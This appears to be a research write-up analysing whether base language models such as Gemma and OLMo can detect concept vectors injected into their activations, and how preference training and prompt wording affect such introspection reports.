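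The negative scores in OLMo make it a serious possibility that a model has a usable signal but connects it to the wrong answer. The model trained on reversed preferences claimed to detect something 21.8 points less often with an injection than without one, so its answers clearly depended on the injection. However, incoherence may explain the whole difference.

Macar and colleagues also report no base-model results for prompts with worked examples, although Lindsey had suggested that such examples might bring the ability out. The prompt would include a few trials with correct answers, some with a real injection and some without. Success on new concepts would show that the base model can use the injection as a cue, though it might have learned the rule for answering from the examples, as with refusal.

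### How much the question matters

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) shows that the usual question can easily miss the ability. The researchers injected a concept vector into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model, while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking about the injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so sampling the model's answers would have revealed almost nothing.

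They then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's work. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% without one. A vaguer question, whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", combined with meaningless filler text, raised accuracy to 84%, where guessing would give 50%. But Pearson-Vogel and colleagues note that a model could answer the vaguer question just because the concept was salient, without noticing any intervention.

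The signal was visible inside the model even when the answer was "no". The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, showed the probability of "yes" rising from about layer 48 of 64, approaching 100% around layer 60, and then falling sharply in the last few layers. Macar and colleagues do not report this measurement for base Gemma.

A second Qwen model gave similarly inconsistent results. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' tests, the model's accuracy was 55% without a document but between 79% and 94% with any of five documents, including one about gardening. If the usual question missed the ability in one out of three models that had it, a null result would raise the probability of absence from 50% to only 75%.

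No prompt works better for every model. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The models tested were all post-trained, so the results don't show that any base model has the ability. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recommend using their method to compare base and post-trained models but leave that comparison for future work.

### A missing "no" can hide the evidence

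The way the gates work creates a more basic problem. If an injection acts by removing a push towards "no", it can have no effect on a model that lacks that push. Suppose that

log-odds of "yes" = −0.4 − n(1 − e)

where n is the default push towards "no" and e is the share of it that the evidence carriers remove. Without an injection, e is 0.

| Model | n | e after injection | "Yes" on control trials | "Yes" on injected trials |
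|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mechanism | 6.5 | 1 | 0.1% | 40% |
| No default "no", carriers intact | 0 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| No default "no", no carriers | 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| A tenth of the default "no", carriers intact | 0.65 | 1 | 26% | 40% |
| Default "no", no carriers | 6.5 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The numbers are illustrative. The first row resembles post-trained Gemma, and the second and third both resemble the base model. The behavioural test can't distinguish the second row from the third, even though the base model already has all the evidence carriers in one of them.

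The test does show that, under the prompts used, base Gemma had neither a strong default "no" for this question nor a strong direct connection from the injection to "yes". A base model with even a tenth of the default "no" and working carriers would have scored about +14 points. If the injection had directly raised the log-odds of "yes" by 6.5, the base model's rate of "yes" answers would have risen from 42.3% to nearly 100%.

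### Did preference training expose the circuit or build it?

The speed of the change suggests that training used components the model already had. A model could hardly build hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers from scratch in 625 updates on OLMo's preference data, which cover subjects such as mathematics, code and following instructions. Training on the multilingual examples alone gave +14.9 points, as much as training on all the data.

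Macar and colleagues conclude in the text that every subject is sufficient, but write in their table's caption that no single one is "necessary or sufficient". Training on safety examples alone gave +3.8 ± 2.7 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero, while the other seven subjects gave between 6.5 and 14.9. The training used little data, but it adjusted matrices throughout the network. These probably contain hundreds of millions of numbers in total, and far fewer would be enough to add a connection.

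The failures of other training methods suggest that DPO built something specific. Training the model on shuffled preferences gave a score near zero, and training it to imitate the better answers did not help. The direction of the preferences evidently matters, which would be odd if any change to the weights could expose an existing circuit.

This argument is weaker than it appears. The SFT model started at −11.5, so shuffled preferences improved the score by about 12 points, almost half of the 26 points gained with correct ones. A model can get from −11.5 to zero by always answering "no", without detecting anything. Only the gain above zero, about 14 points with correct preferences, requires the answer to depend on the injection.

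Gemma fits the exposure reading less well than OLMo does. Short DPO took the base model to +4.6 points at best, compared with +38.2 for the official version, and one of the three settings gave −4.9. Macar and colleagues suggest that Gemma's full post-training includes stages or data they could not reproduce. Their experiments don't show whether the extra training mostly added new structure or further strengthened old parts.

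Macar and colleagues trained a single bias vector for the post-trained model. Adding it at every token raised detection of new concepts by 74.7 points without any false claims. They conclude that the vector mainly amplified existing components, but they report no such experiment on the base model. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to detect injections of concepts it had not seen in training, but success after changing the weights would be weaker evidence of what a base model already had.

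A commenter in the online discussion of the Gemma results proposed that preference training adds a pathway that uses representations the model already has, as it may do for refusal. This fits the evidence well. Many of the carriers respond to subjects like geology and astronomy, which appear in any base model's pretraining data. The main gate responds to text that leads up to an emphatic "no", which is also common on the web. Preference training could have added the connection through which a question about injected thoughts turns the gate on, the connection through which the carriers turn it off, or both.

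### What do the models notice?

How likely a base model is to have the mechanism also depends on what the mechanism detects. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports injecting 821 concepts into two of the largest open models, both post-trained. The models often noticed an injection but guessed the wrong concept. In Qwen3-235B, 74.8% of the wrong guesses were "apple". Stopping the injection before the model began its answer left detection almost unchanged, but for injections at later layers, the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is.

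Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish an injection from an unusual prompt. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injections. The results are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity.

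If that is right, the ability is less impressive as introspection, but part of it is more likely to exist in base models. Noticing that something doesn't fit its context is useful for predicting text, so pretraining could well have produced a general detector for it. Post-training would then have had to connect that detector to the model's answers about injected thoughts.

Other results cast doubt on the yes-or-no test itself. Lederman and Mahowald also asked models whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, steered models answered "yes" to this as often as they did about themselves, which suggests that the question's wording biases the answers. At some layers they did answer "yes" more often about themselves, but even there, at one setting, Qwen claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*,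 also consider the test confounded in small models, because steering itself biases the models' answers.

*Introspection via localization* avoids the problem by asking a model where the researcher injected the thought. This question would suit base models particularly well, because a general tendency to answer "yes" wouldn't affect their accuracy.

### Which part is missing?

The evidence supports the absence of some parts much better than others:

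| Claim about base Gemma | Support |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably report injections when asked in plain text | Strong |
| It has no strong default "no" for this question | Strong for the prompts tested |
| It lacks a working link from the carriers to the gates | Moderate at best, since the link may have had nothing to act on |
| It lacks the gates themselves | Weak, since two of three appear in weaker form |
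| It lacks the evidence carriers | None reported |

There is therefore good evidence that, with these prompts, base Gemma does not reliably report injected thoughts and that post-training changed this, but not that the circuit is absent in base models. OLMo shows a similar pattern, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to Gemma.

An ordinary probe would not show whether the carriers were absent before post-training, because the researcher adds the vector to the activations and some trace of it will be there in any network. To provide evidence on this, a probe would have to recognise injections of concepts it was not trained on, and do so better in the finished base model than in a very early pretraining checkpoint.

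Combining the two models would be a more direct test. A researcher could inject a concept into base Gemma, run it through layer 44, and pass the activations to the post-trained model's remaining layers. If the hybrid reported injections but rarely claimed one when there was none, the base model's early layers would already supply the evidence that the gates use. If it failed, the researcher would have to check that it could still answer ordinary yes-or-no questions before drawing any conclusion.

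Adding a trained bias vector to the base model could test whether the carriers and gates are already linked there. The vector could supply the missing default "no" but probably not the link itself. If the base model then detected new concepts, most of the link was probably there already. If the vector only made it answer "no" to everything, while the same training worked on the post-trained model, there would be much better evidence that the link was missing.
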